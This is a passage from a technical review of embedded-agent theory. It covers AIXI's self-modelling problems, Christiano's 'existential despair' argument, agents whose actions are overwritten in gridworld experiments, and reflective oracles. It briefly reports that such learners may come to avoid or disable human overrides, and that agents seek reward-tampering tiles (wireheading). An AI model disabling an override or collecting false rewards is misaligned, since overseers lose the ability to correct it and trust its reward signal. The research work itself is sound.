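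where $u$ measures how good the outcome is and $\gamma$ discounts the future. The best agent is the initial program, up to some maximum length, that has the highest value.

AIXI's formula takes a maximum at every future step, whereas this one takes a single maximum, over the program that exists at the start, and assigns probabilities to everything later. It therefore does not assume self-trust. An anvil appears in the sum as a high probability that the next $\pi$ will be useless, so the formula needs no special rule for the damage. The sum accounts in the same way for a fault that changes the agent's behaviour without stopping it.

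That generality leaves the framework without an account of learning. AIXI has a definite prior and a rule for updating it on percepts. Orseau and Ring's $\rho$ represents the laws of the agent's universe, and Hibbard notes that their framework has no equation for computing it, because it makes no assumption about what the agent observes. Orseau and Ring themselves write that "we greatly lack insight into" $\rho$. The formula can be used to find the best initial program only by someone who already knows how the world affects the machines inside it.

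## Whether an embedded AIXI would believe its choices have effects

The anvil argument assumes that AIXI expects its commands to affect the world. In *AIXI and Existential Despair* (2011), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that a physical approximation of AIXI would probably lose that expectation. Once it had learned enough physics, it would find that physics already explains everything its computer does, and it would begin to doubt that its decisions had any effect and behave erratically. Christiano considered this a worse failure than self-destruction.

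### A box with two wires

Christiano's agent, A, runs on a computer inside an indestructible box, so an anvil can't destroy it. A receives percepts through an input wire, W1, and sends commands through an output wire, W2. The universe follows simple laws from a simple starting state, and A can infer both. Christiano supposes that a program simulating this universe needs another 10,000 bits to specify the signals on the two wires.

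Two programs then predict A's percepts perfectly. Model 1 simulates the universe, overwrites the signal on W2 with A's outputs, and reports what arrives on W1. This is the kind of simulation that made the anvil look harmless. Model 2 simulates the universe, including A's computer, and reports what arrives on W1 without using A's outputs. The overwriting is unnecessary because the simulated computer puts the same signals on the simulated W2.

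The two models describe the same actual events and differ only in what would have happened if A's output had been different. Under Model 1, a different output would have changed the signal on W2 and perhaps A's later percepts, while under Model 2 it would have changed nothing. A plans by comparing what would happen under different outputs, so its choices depend on a difference that it cannot detect from its data.

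A commenter on the essay objected that Model 2 could be right only if someone had cut W2. But A would notice a cut wire, whereas here it sends a command and sees the result. Model 2 predicts both the command and the result, whatever experiment A decides to try, because the simulated computer produces that decision too.

### Ten thousand bits

Model 2 is shorter because it omits the instructions for finding W2 and setting its voltage at the right times. Christiano estimates the difference at around 10,000 bits. The prior odds are therefore $2^{10000}$ to 1 in favour of Model 2, or about $10^{3010}$ to 1. Since both models give every percept probability 1, no observation changes these odds.

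The 10,000-bit figure is an assumption and is probably too high. Another reader pointed out that Model 2 also has to locate W1, and that W2 may be easy to find from there. Christiano agreed that Model 1 would then need substantially fewer extra bits, partly because it is given A's outputs, but he thought the difference would still be large enough for his argument. For example, a program could use those outputs to search the simulated world for a wire whose past signals match them, and control that wire from then on. This search might take only a few hundred bits. Even a 20-bit gap would favor Model 2 by about a million to 1, but the size of the gap matters for what follows.

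### What would decide the agent's actions

Near-certainty about Model 2 doesn't tell A what to do. Let $w_i$ be the weight of Model $i$, and $V_i^{\pi}$ the reward that policy $\pi$ would earn under it. The difference between two policies is

$$V^{\pi}-V^{\pi'} = w_1\,(V_1^{\pi}-V_1^{\pi'}) + w_2\,(V_2^{\pi}-V_2^{\pi'}) + w_3\,(V_3^{\pi}-V_3^{\pi'}) + \ldots$$

All policies earn the same under Model 2, so the second term is zero however large $w_2$ is. If Models 1 and 2 were the only candidates, A would act as if it were certain of Model 1, and its uncertainty would not make it more careful. The anvil problem would then return once the box could be destroyed.

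But the mixture also contains programs longer than Model 2 and shorter than Model 1. Christiano's Model 3, which is deliberately silly, ignores A's outputs unless A sends the 19-bit string 0011011000111010100, in which case A receives a large reward on the next step. Suppose, for illustration, that the rest of the rule takes another 81 bits.

| Model | What it does with A's outputs | Bits more than Model 2 | Effect on A's choice |
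|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Writes them onto W2 | 10,000 | Favours commands with good physical results |
| 2 | Ignores them | 0 | None |
| 3 | Ignores them, except for one string | 100 | Favours sending the string |

On these figures Model 3 has $2^{9900}$ times the weight of Model 1, so A sends the string. No reward comes, which refutes Model 3, and A moves on to Model 4, which has the same form but a different string. There are more than half a million strings of that length. Christiano expects behaviour as arbitrary as this, though not this exact behaviour, since other strange models would lead A to act differently.

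Besides Model 2's lead, this step requires strange rules to be shorter than the instructions that connect A to W2. That is nearly certain with a gap of 10,000 bits, but with a gap of a few hundred it depends on the lengths of the actual programs, which neither Christiano nor his readers worked out.

Some of the intermediate models may also be sensible. One reader described a program that simulates the world, including A, and infers what would follow if A's computation returned a given output. Under that program, physics produces A's choices and the choices still matter. The reader thought rewards might teach A to act on the program. Christiano agreed that rewards might teach A to behave that way, but doubted that A would ever believe the program.

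### An agent that cannot simulate itself

Up to this point, Christiano had asked readers to pretend that A performs perfect induction. A real A is part of the world it models and cannot fully simulate it, which Christiano saw as a possible way around the problem. To check Model 1's prediction for W2, A only has to compare the signal with its own output. To check Model 2's prediction, it would have to simulate its own computer, which it has time to do for only a few signals. A also treats its output as an open variable, so it may give zero probability to the claim that the two models always agree. In that case, each agreement looks like another coincidence, and Model 2 loses weight for each signal A could not verify.

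An illustration shows how long this might take. Suppose Model 1 gives the data at each step probability 1, while A's uncertainty about Model 2's predictions lowers its figure to 0.99. Model 2 then loses $-\log_2 0.99 \approx 0.0145$ bits per step, and it needs

$$\frac{10{,}000}{0.0145} \approx 690{,}000$$

steps to lose its lead. At one step per second, that is eight days. If Model 2 gave the data only probability 0.5, it would lose a whole bit per step and the lead would be gone in under three hours.

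Christiano thought the escape would probably fail, and that relying on an AI's failure to realise something is fragile. One reason is that a good inference program would not treat unverified predictions this way. It would give some fixed probability to the hypothesis that Model 2 gets every signal right, which would limit the loss. If that probability were 1 in 1,000, Model 2 could never lose more than about 10 of its 10,000 bits.

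A might also be able to watch its own hardware, such as the register that sets the voltage on W2. Model 1 overrides only the wire, so it has to predict the register from physics, as Model 2 does, and it gains nothing when A has seen the register. It gains only when A sees the signal without seeing what produced it. If that happened at 1 step in 100, the 690,000 steps in the illustration would become 69 million, or more than two years.

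Finally, A's inference program might use the fact that an algorithm produces A's outputs, just as an aid to computation. A would then assign positive probability to Models 1 and 2 being equivalent, and the evidence would eventually move it towards Model 2.

All three considerations involve abilities that designers would normally want, so if Christiano is right, an agent could become more prone to this failure as it got better at reasoning about itself.

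### Whether Model 2 is among the hypotheses

Ideal AIXI's mixture contains no world with a working AIXI in it. Christiano's pretence that A performs perfect induction therefore conflicts with his assumption that a program can simulate A's whole universe. Because the mixture does not contain Model 2, the argument as he stated it does not apply to ideal AIXI, although no real machine has this defence.

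This defence has two limits. An incomputable policy can still produce a computable sequence of actions, for instance if AIXI settles on one good command and repeats it forever. A program with that command built in would then fit the data perfectly while ignoring the command AIXI actually sends. The defence also fails for versions of AIXI that use a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs that can themselves use the oracle. Wyeth and Hutter note that these agents are no harder to compute than the worlds they consider.

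It fails for computable approximations too, since a computable agent can exist in a computable world. Another reader defended it by arguing that A could never entertain the hypothesis, because to get a prediction from Model 2, A would have to simulate itself getting a prediction from Model 2, and so on without end. Christiano had answered a similar objection by saying that he couldn't model himself either, and still believed that physical law produces human behaviour. His answer seems right for any agent that can reason about a program without running it. But an approximation that gave weight only to programs it had run to completion would never give Model 2 any weight.

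### Whether free actions favour Model 1

Wyeth replied to Christiano in *Responses to ~all criticisms of AIXI* (2025). He mainly objects that Hutter gives the environment programs the actions as an extra input, which doesn't count toward the programs' length. He argues that as long as AIXI sees its actuators do what it chose, its choice explains their movements perfectly and is a strictly simpler explanation than any physical account.

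For ideal AIXI this is mostly right, because in general no program in the mixture can compute AIXI's choices, so a program can only get them by reading the input. For an approximation it is less clear. Because A's outputs are given as input, Model 2 gains no weight by predicting them, but it keeps the lead it had at the start. Connecting the input tape to a wire in the simulated world still takes extra code, which is what Christiano's 10,000 bits are for. Model 2 needs no extra code for the outputs, since they follow from the physics it already needs to predict the percepts.

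The answer therefore depends largely on how much of the world A models. Suppose A is the robot cleaner, and its best model covers rooms, furniture and dust but no circuits. A version of Model 2 would also have to describe the cleaner's computer and software. If that description took a million bits and connecting the commands to the wheels took 10,000, the version that reads the commands would be 990,000 bits shorter. Christiano says the same problem arises for an agent with only a local and imperfect model of the world, but he doesn't show it, and his case seems weakest there. Wyeth's reply should hold for an approximation with a coarse model, but weaken as the model comes to include the agent's own hardware.

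Tampering could also reveal a difference between Models 1 and 2, because A might choose one command and see another take effect. Wyeth accepts that AIXI would learn from such mismatches that the environment can interfere with its actuators. He claims that a modified AIXI would believe it had free will exactly when it did. In a comment on Christiano's essay, he says the argument applies mainly to agents whose actions others can corrupt and to agents that use one distribution to predict both actions and percepts.

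### Whether the remaining models cancel

Wyeth also argues that even if Christiano were right about the weights, "nihilistic" considerations would probably cancel out when AIXI compared its actions. This is exactly true for Model 2, as Christiano had already said. Ideal AIXI could therefore put almost all its weight on models whose predictions don't depend on its outputs and still choose sensibly, provided sensible models dominated the rest.

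In an approximation of AIXI, Model 1 might have no influence at all. Double-precision arithmetic cannot represent a positive number smaller than about $2^{-1074}$, so it would round a weight of $2^{-10000}$ to zero. An agent that sampled a few thousand models in proportion to their weights would almost certainly never draw Model 1. In either case, all actions might look equally good. The obvious remedy is to discard, before comparing actions, every model whose predictions don't depend on the agent's outputs. One of Christiano's readers argued that this would hardly change the decision rule.

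Model 3 would not be removed, since it does respond to one string. Another reader suggested that such models come in pairs, with one program adding some reward after a given string and another of the same length subtracting it. The two would keep equal weight until A sends the string, so their effects would cancel. Christiano had already considered whether all the strange models might cancel, comparing the question to discussions of Pascal's Wager, and had called this "outlandishly unlikely".

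If the gap is anywhere near 10,000 bits, the arithmetic supports him, because approximate cancellation would still leave Model 3 with far more weight than Model 1. For example, if subtracting a reward takes one bit more than adding it, half the effect of Model 3 survives, and its effective weight is still $2^{9899}$ times that of Model 1.

Limits on reward can also break the symmetry. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and A currently receives 0.9 per step. A strange model can then predict that sending the string will raise the reward by at most 0.1, or lower it by as much as 0.9. If A gave these two extreme predictions equal weight, it would avoid the string. If A were receiving 0.1 per step, the same weights would lead it to send the string.

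Removing the limits makes matters worse. In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, de Blanc (2009) considered an agent whose hypotheses include all computable functions. He proved, under assumptions, one of which he thought might be implausible, that if the agent's utility function is unbounded, the expected utility of every policy is undefined. One therefore can't rely on gains and losses to cancel.

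Even with bounded rewards, AIXI's definition doesn't settle whether the effects of strange models cancel out, because the lengths of programs, and so their weights, depend on the choice of universal computer. For prediction, changing the computer changes the bound on the number of errors only by a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that there is no comparable guarantee for AIXI's behaviour.

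Leike and Hutter's *indifference prior* makes every policy optimal. The agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and a lifetime of $m$ steps. The prior puts a string of $m$ bits in front of every program, and each 1 in the string swaps the two actions at the corresponding step. All strings have equal weight, so for every program that rewards action 0, another of equal weight gives the same reward for action 1. These pairs cancel out, leaving the agent's behaviour to depend only on how it breaks ties. Sensible models cancel along with strange ones. Normally, an agent that sends "forward" and moves forward could reject a model with the wires reversed. Here experience doesn't help, because every step has its own bit and past steps give no information about the next one.

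Their *dogmatic prior* does the opposite and makes the agent's behavior depend on one strange hypothesis. It gives weight ½ to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows some fixed computable policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. An ordinary universal mixture gets a small weight, ε/2. An agent that follows the policy never tests what happens if it deviates, so the strange hypothesis never loses weight. With ε = 0.01, deviating is worth at most 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent would therefore stick to a policy worth 0.02 even if abandoning it were worth 1 under the ordinary mixture.

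Leike and Hutter constructed both priors to make AIXI behave badly, and they call the universal computer behind the indifference prior unnatural. Their results show that strange models can determine AIXI's behavior even when the prior is universal, but not that they would do so under a more ordinary prior. A claim that strange models cancel out therefore needs an argument about the particular prior. For an approximation of AIXI, it also needs an argument about which programs the agent's search would find.

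## Experiments with learning agents whose actions are overwritten

Nobody can run AIXI to see whether it would take its own unreliable actions into account, but researchers have tested much simpler learners. A program that learns by trial and error has to try actions it doesn't yet rate highly, so its programmers usually make it act at random some of the time. These random steps slightly reduce the learner's control over its actions. Whether it takes them into account depends on one term in the rule that updates its estimates.

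### Walking beside a cliff

The standard example comes from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning*. An agent crosses a grid from a start cell to a goal cell, and the shortest route runs along the edge of a cliff. In the version taught at the University of British Columbia (2021), the agent loses 1 point for each move and 100 points for falling off, which also sends it back to the start. The agent usually makes the move it rates best, but with a small probability ε, here 0.1, it picks one of the four directions at random.

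The agent keeps a table of numbers $Q(s,a)$, its estimates of the total reward that will follow if it takes action $a$ in cell $s$. After each move it shifts one entry towards a new target. One rule for doing this is SARSA, named after the sequence it uses (state, action, reward, state, action):

$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\,[\,r_t + \gamma\,Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}) - Q(s_t,a_t)\,].$$

Another is Q-learning:

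$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\,[\,r_t + \gamma\,\max_{b} Q(s_{t+1},b) - Q(s_t,a_t)\,].$$

Here $\alpha$ is the size of the shift and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. SARSA's target uses the action the agent actually takes next, random or not, while Q-learning's target uses the action with the highest value in the table, even if the agent then takes a different one.

*Temporal Difference Learning*, an online tutorial, compares the two estimates for a move down to the edge. To put illustrative numbers on them, suppose that from the edge cell the best move is worth −5, two other harmless moves are worth −7 each, and stepping off is worth −115. The agent makes the best move 92.5 per cent of the time and each of the others 2.5 per cent of the time. Without discounting, Q-learning's target for the move down is $-1-5=-6$. SARSA's target is, on average,

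$$-1 + 0.925(-5) + 0.05(-7) + 0.025(-115) = -8.85.$$

Each further step along the edge carries the same 2.5 per cent risk of a fall, and that risk lowers the expected score by at least 2.5 points, whereas walking one row further in adds only two moves in total. SARSA therefore learns to keep away from the edge, while Q-learning learns to walk along it. Q-learning earns less during training, as the tutorial *A Cliffhanger* points out, because it ignores its own random steps. Its path would be the better one if the random steps stopped.

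More falls would not correct Q-learning. Each fall lowers the table's entry for stepping off the edge, but Q-learning estimates future reward from the highest entry for the next state, so the lowered entry has no effect on that estimate. AIXI's planning formula also takes a maximum over later actions, which excludes low-valued actions in the same way.

### Whisky and gold

On the cliff, the agent slips equally often wherever it goes, but *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a task in which the agent can lose control through its own choice. A flask of whisky lies on the direct path to a nearby gold coin. The coin is worth 50 points and ends the episode, the whisky is worth 5, and each move costs 1. An episode lasts at most 100 moves. The agent explores at random 20 per cent of the time when sober, and 90 per cent of the time for the rest of the episode once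 it drinks. It can observe whether it has drunk the whisky, so it could in principle learn the effect of drinking.

If the direct path takes $n$ moves, an agent in full control would earn $50+5-n$ by drinking and $50-(n+2)$ by walking round the flask, so the whisky would be worth 7 points to it. When a drunk agent tries to go right, its choice takes effect only 10 per cent of the time. The other 90 per cent of its moves are random, and a quarter of those also go right, so it goes right 32.5 per cent of the time and left 22.5 per cent. Away from the walls it advances one cell every ten moves on average, so with two or three cells to go it loses more points to the delay than it gains from the whisky.

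Leike and colleagues trained Rainbow, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network instead of a table, and it learned to drink. When they replaced its Q-learning update with SARSA's, it learned to walk around the flask. They trained each agent for a million steps with 20 random seeds and discarded the worst quarter of the runs, which makes the results look smoother than they were. The comparison is still good because the two agents differed only in their update rule.

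Rainbow normally uses the rewards from several successive steps in its target, and Leike and colleagues had to turn this feature off. With three steps, they report, the agent quickly learns to avoid the whisky. Its target is then

$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \gamma^3 \max_b Q(s_{t+3},b),$$

where the first three rewards come from moves the agent really made, including its drunken ones. The maximum still assumes full control, but only from the fourth move onwards. On such a short path that is enough to change the agent's choice.

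### A decision process with modified actions

Leike and colleagues attributed their result to the difference between on-policy and off-policy learning. SARSA evaluates the policy the agent follows, while Q-learning evaluates the best policy it could follow. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that this isn't quite the right distinction.

They started from the Markov decision process, the usual model for such tasks, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. It consists of a set of states $\mathcal S$, a set of actions $\mathcal A$, transition probabilities $P_S$, a reward function $R$ and a discount factor $\gamma$. A modified-action Markov decision process adds one more component,

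$$P_A(a' \mid \pi, s),$$

the probability that the agent executes action $a'$ in state $s$ when its policy is $\pi$. If $P_A(a'\mid\pi,s)=\pi(a'\mid s)$, nothing interferes and the ordinary model returns. Otherwise $P_A$ can represent a damaged motor, for example, or errors introduced by compressing a policy to fit on a smaller chip. It is more general in one respect than the corruption function $f$ of later work on AIXI, which depends on the intended action and the history. $P_A$ takes the whole policy as input, so the interference in one state can depend on what the agent would do in another.

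When actions can be overwritten, the "next action" in SARSA's rule could be the one the policy selects or the one the agent executes. Langlois and Everitt call the first version Virtual Sarsa and the second Empirical Sarsa. They also tested an evolution strategy, which tries variations of a whole policy and favours those that receive more total reward, ignoring individual steps.

| Algorithm | How it values the next state | What it converges to or searches for | Drinks the whisky? |
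|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | By the best available action | The best policy for a world without interference | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | By an action drawn from its own policy | The same policy as Q-learning | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | By the action it executes | A policy that allows for later interference but not for interference with the present action | No |
| Evolution strategy | It doesn't; it compares total rewards | The best policy given the interference | No |

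Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and still drinks, so learning about its own policy isn't enough to prevent this. The agent has to learn its values from the actions it executes. Langlois and Everitt's proofs of the convergence results in the first three rows assume that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. For both versions of Sarsa, the proofs also assume that the agent shifts over time to the actions it rates best.

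Empirical Sarsa needs a further condition, because sometimes no policy satisfies its equations. In one example the agent has three actions and $\gamma=0.9$. Action 1 is worth 2 and action 2 is worth −2. Action 3 gives a reward of 1 and lets the agent choose again, but if the policy *always* chooses action 3, the world executes action 2 instead. As long as the policy sometimes chooses action 1, action 3 is worth at least $1+0.9\times 2=2.8$, so the agent should always choose it. But once the policy always chooses action 3, that action is worth only $1-0.9\times 2=-0.8$, so the agent should stop choosing it.

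For their whisky experiment, Langlois and Everitt shrank the grid from 6 by 3 cells to 4 by 2. Random moves do less harm on a small grid, so they biased them away from the gold. After the whisky, a random move replaces the agent's choice 90 per cent of the time, going left or down with probability 0.4 each and right or up with probability 0.1 each. An agent trying to go right therefore does so 19 per cent of the time and goes left 36 per cent of the time. All runs of the same algorithm ended with the same behaviour. (The paper gives the number of runs as 10 in one place and 15 in another, and the training length as 10 million or 100 million steps.)

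A second experiment isolates the case Empirical Sarsa cannot handle. The agent makes a single choice among three arms that pay 1, 0 and −1, and the world favours whichever arms the policy considers unlikely:

$$P_A(a'\mid\pi) = \frac{e^{-3\pi(a')}}{\sum_{b} e^{-3\pi(b)}}.$$

Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa settled on the first arm. The world executed that arm only 2.4 per cent of the time and split the rest between the other two, for an average reward of −0.46. Choosing uniformly at random would have earned 0. The evolution strategy learned to give the three arms probabilities of 0.02, 0.33 and 0.65, which made the world pick the first arm most often, and earned 0.55. Empirical Sarsa does no better than Q-learning here because it can only learn about interference with later steps, and this task has none. It assumes its current action is certain to be executed, an assumption that also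 appears in the one-step planning of some later AIXI variants.

Langlois and Everitt point out that Q-learning would avoid the whisky if the agent recorded the action it chose instead of the one it executed. Write $f(a'\mid s,a)$ for the chance that the agent executes $a'$ in state $s$ when it intended $a$. From the agent's side, the world then has the transition probabilities

$$\tilde P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t) = \sum_{a'} f(a'\mid s_t,a_t)\,P_S(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a'),$$

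which form an ordinary Markov decision process. "Right" becomes a command that seldom moves a drunk agent to the right, and even the best command available after drinking has a low value. The maximum is harmless in this case because it ranges over commands whose unreliability the table already reflects. The robot cleaner could learn about its worn motor for the same reason. This remedy doesn't work for interference that depends on the whole policy, as in the three-armed example.

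Designers don't always want a learning algorithm to account for modifications to its actions, because such an algorithm may also learn to avoid or disable a human override. An algorithm that ignores modifications has no incentive to do this.

### Language models and the whisky

These experiments date from 2017 and 2021 and use tiny grids. In 2026 two groups gave versions of the whisky task to large language models, which can apply general knowledge to the task and revise a plan by reasoning in words.

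*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The description called the whisky an "item" worth 5 points but didn't mention that taking it would randomise 90 per cent of later moves. Each model wrote out all its moves in advance, so it couldn't correct its course after a random move. With a fixed prompt, both models kept taking the whisky and scored about 1 point. When they could review their rewards after every three attempts and rewrite their own instructions, both switched to the detour within one round and scored about 44. Q-learning would have kept taking the whisky, however many attempts it made. The models, in effect, compared the total rewards of whole plans, as the evolution strategy does, but needed only a few attempts.

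Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, ran four models on a text version of the task without any training and describe it as nearly solved. The average scores were 43.81 for GPT-4.1-mini, 44.17 and 45.06 for two versions of Qwen3-235B, and 47.87 for GPT-5-mini, against an estimated maximum of about 45. GPT-5-mini scored above both that maximum and the 44 points that Gallego's agents earned by walking round the flask, possibly because it sometimes drank the whisky and still walked straight to the gold. Çağatan and Zhao write that drinking raises the agent's exploration rate, so that most of its actions become random, but they don't explain how they applied this to a language model, which has no built-in exploration rate. If the models kept control of their moves after drinking, then drinking was the right choice and the scores are not evidence about lost control.

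### From update rules to AIXI

Naive AIXI, which takes its recorded actions at face value, would probably drink the whisky. Once it knew the grid and the rewards, its formula would give the whisky route a value 7 points higher than the detour, and the random moves in its record would not change this. This conclusion comes from the formula, and Q-learning's behaviour adds little support to it.

Q-learning's failure also does not show that a Bayesian agent must fail. Q-learning's table does not record how often a chosen action is actually executed, so it discards that evidence as it arrives, whereas AIXI keeps its whole history. A relative of AIXI that assigned probabilities to its own actions could learn from its history that they became erratic after the whisky and predict the same next time. It would need a prior belief about its actions and a rule for using that belief in planning, and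 the SARSA experiments test neither.

SARSA's success in the whisky task may not carry over to agents in the physical world. The grid resets after every episode, so an agent can drink the whisky thousands of times and average the results. SARSA's convergence proofs require infinitely many visits to every state. A physical agent may get only one chance to learn that a fall destroys its processor. The task also shows the agent whether it has drunk the whisky, while a computer with a damaged memory chip may receive no such signal.

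So far, researchers have tested approximations of AIXI with kinds of tampering other than overwritten actions. In *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019) placed one such agent in grids from 7 to 20 cells wide, each with a special tile that tampered with the agent's rewards or observations but never interfered with its moves. Agents that planned far enough ahead consistently went to the tile to collect the false rewards.

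## Agents that predict their own choices

An AIXI-style agent that learned from its own erratic behavior would have to assign probabilities to its own actions. Since the 1970s, philosophers have disagreed about whether an agent can do this for an action it is still deciding on. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argue that it cannot, a thesis known as "deliberation crowds out prediction". James Joyce, Wlodek Rabinowicz and Alan Hájek are among those who disagree.

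### Betting on one's own choice

One way to measure someone's probability for an event is to find the highest price she would pay for a bet on it. Someone who will pay at most 70 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains has a probability of 0.7 for rain. Spohn and Levi argue that this method fails when the event is her own choice.

Suppose Ann is choosing between a walk, worth 10 to her, and a film, worth 6. A ticket that costs 0.50 pays 5 if she sees the film. She should buy it and see the film, because 6 + 5 − 0.50 = 10.50, more than the walk's 10. Another ticket at the same odds costs 0.10 and pays 1 if she sees the film. She should refuse it, because 6 + 1 − 0.10 = 6.90, less than the walk's 10. *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?* (Rabinowicz, 2002) presents this argument before criticising it. According to the argument, Ann's willingness to bet depends on the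 net gain and on how much she values the option, not on the odds, so we can infer what she wants from her bets but not what she expects to do.

In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) considers a bet on the option an agent prefers. Ann prefers a walk to a film. She should pay any price below 5 for a ticket that pays 5 if she walks, since she can buy it, walk and collect. Her betting rate on the walk is therefore 1, and if that rate is also her probability, she is certain that she will walk. But Levi holds that anyone choosing between options must regard each of them as a serious possibility, so the film is no longer an option for Ann. The same would happen in every decision, so the only options left would be those a rational agent might choose, and a theory of rational choice would never rule anything out. Levi thinks this makes the theory idle, though he doesn't call it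 a contradiction. He avoids the result by denying that agents should assign probabilities to their options at all.

Spohn and Levi also argue that such probabilities are useless. Ann chooses by comparing what would follow from the walk with what would follow from the film, and this comparison doesn't use the probability that she will pick the walk.

Rabinowicz replies that the betting argument treats two offers as one. Ann may be ready to both buy the ticket and walk without being ready to buy the ticket on its own. If she has any doubt about whether she will walk, she would be unwise to pay 4.99 for a chance to win 5. Levi answers that his example rules out this doubt. "Buy the ticket and walk" is one of Ann's options, and treating something as an option means assuming that it will happen if she chooses it. If she doubts that, she is no longer deliberating about the walk, and Levi has no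 objection to her predicting it.

Levi's answer assumes that an agent executes the action it chooses, and action corruption violates this assumption. Suppose Ann has a bad knee and thinks that if she sets out, she will finish the walk with probability 0.8. If she still prefers to set out, she should pay up to 0.8 × 5 = 4 for a ticket that pays 5 if she finishes. Her betting rate is now 0.8, which is useful to her. It is the probability of an executed action given an intended one, and Levi's argument doesn't apply to it.

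Levi's thesis also allows an agent to predict choices it isn't making yet. He therefore rejects the common assumption that, in a decision with several stages, choosing step by step is equivalent to choosing a complete strategy at the start.

Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation welcomes prediction*, rejects the thesis altogether. He sorts the arguments for it into four groups, concerning agency, the emptiness of choice rules, betting and decision theory, and argues against each. He also suggests many theoretical uses for the probabilities in question. Vavova (2016), in *Deliberation and Prediction*, accepts some of his criticisms but thinks he overlooks the most plausible version of the thesis and the best argument for it. Joyce's work with Allan Gibbard on a condition called self-ratification suggests one use for these probabilities. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015)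 describes it as covering cases in which a person's act is evidence about hidden conditions that affect which act is rational.

For a machine, the objection that probabilities for its own choices are useless matters more than the betting argument. Its designers can store a probability for each of its outputs whether or not it could sensibly bet on them, and Levi grants that an agent can have such probabilities without contradiction. An agent may well have no use for the probability of its present choice, but it can use the probabilities of later choices to evaluate its present options. For example, the value of going through a door can depend on what the agent will do on the other side.

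### What AIXI leaves out

Wyeth writes in a footnote that "for AIXI, deliberation crowds out prediction." AIXI's mixture assigns probabilities only to percepts, not to actions, and AIXI evaluates each action by what it expects to follow, much as Levi recommends.

Levi's thesis concerns only the choice an agent is making now, but AIXI has no probabilities for any of its actions, past, present or future. It therefore lacks the two useful probabilities, which are the chance that it will execute the action it chooses and the chance that it will choose a given action later.

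Because AIXI's actions have a separate tape, it also doesn't have to work out which events are its actions. An embedded agent must do this before it can predict anything. When the robot cleaner goes forward, its processor selects a command, a register stores it, a current flows to the motor and the wheels turn. If the cleaner counts the contents of the register as its action, radiation that flips a bit there corrupts the action. If it instead counts the command the processor selected, the flipped bit is an event in its environment, like a slipping wheel. A doctoral thesis by Herrmann focuses on this problem of action identification. According to Wyeth, the thesis is more philosophical than his own work, but both study how an embedded agent with unlimited computing power should act.

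### Why an optimiser usually falls outside its own class

An agent that predicts itself by weighing hypotheses needs a hypothesis that describes its own behaviour. If the agent chooses the best response to everything in some class of hypotheses, that response is usually outside the class.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example in which a player's best response is not among the policies it believes the other player might follow. Two players repeat a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Each believes that the other follows one of a list of policies. Policy $\pi_t$ cooperates until step $t$ or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. Another policy on the list never defects first. The best response is to cooperate until the other player's defection seems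 close enough and then defect forever, which is also a policy on the list. But if the list also includes tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, the best response is no longer on the list.

A universal class creates a computability problem, which Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015) explain for Solomonoff's predictor in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*. The predictor needs the next bit from every program in its class, but some programs run forever without printing one. To avoid waiting for them, it would need a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that can tell whether a program will ever stop. Such an oracle works only for programs that don't use it, so a predictor that uses the oracle is not among the programs it can predict.

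A stronger oracle of the same kind would not help. A program $D$ can ask the oracle whether $D$ itself will print 0 or 1 and then print the other digit, so any definite answer the oracle gives is wrong.

Two players can produce the same contradiction. In the game of matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with access to each other's code. If each tries to run the other, neither finishes. If each could somehow predict the other correctly, no outcome would be consistent. When the first shows heads, the second shows tails, but then the first would have foreseen this and shown tails. In *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, Askell (2019) similarly proposes that it will not always be possible to predict what free agents in general do, even with full information about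 the agent and its situation, and even if the agent uses no randomness.

### Oracles that may answer at random

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano escape the contradiction by allowing the oracle to randomise. A *reflective oracle* $O$ takes three inputs: a program $M$, an input $x$ for that program, and a fraction $p$ between 0 and 1. The query asks whether $M$ prints 1 with probability greater than $p$. The program $M$ may toss coins, and it may query the same oracle, even about itself. If $\lambda(1\mid x)$ and $\lambda(0\mid x)$ are the probabilities that $M$ prints 1 and 0, the oracle has to satisfy two rules:

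$$\lambda(1\mid x) > p \;\Rightarrow\; O(M,x,p)=1, \qquad \lambda(0\mid x) > 1-p \;\Rightarrow\; O(M,x,p)=0.$$

If neither condition holds, the oracle may give either answer or choose between them at random.

Suppose $D$ queries this oracle about itself with $p=\tfrac12$ and prints the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability $q$, then $D$ prints 1 with probability $1-q$.

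- If $q<\tfrac12$, then $D$ prints 1 more than half the time. The rules require the oracle to answer 1 always, which makes $q=1$, a contradiction.
- If $q>\tfrac12$, then $D$ prints 0 more than half the time. The rules require the oracle to answer 0 always, which makes $q=0$, also a contradiction.
- If $q=\tfrac12$, then $D$ prints each digit half the time. Its probability of printing 1 is exactly at the threshold, where the rules allow a random answer.

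The oracle must therefore choose its answer by tossing a fair coin. $D$ still does the opposite of the oracle's answer, but this no longer makes the oracle wrong, because its answers are about $D$'s probabilities and not about a particular run.

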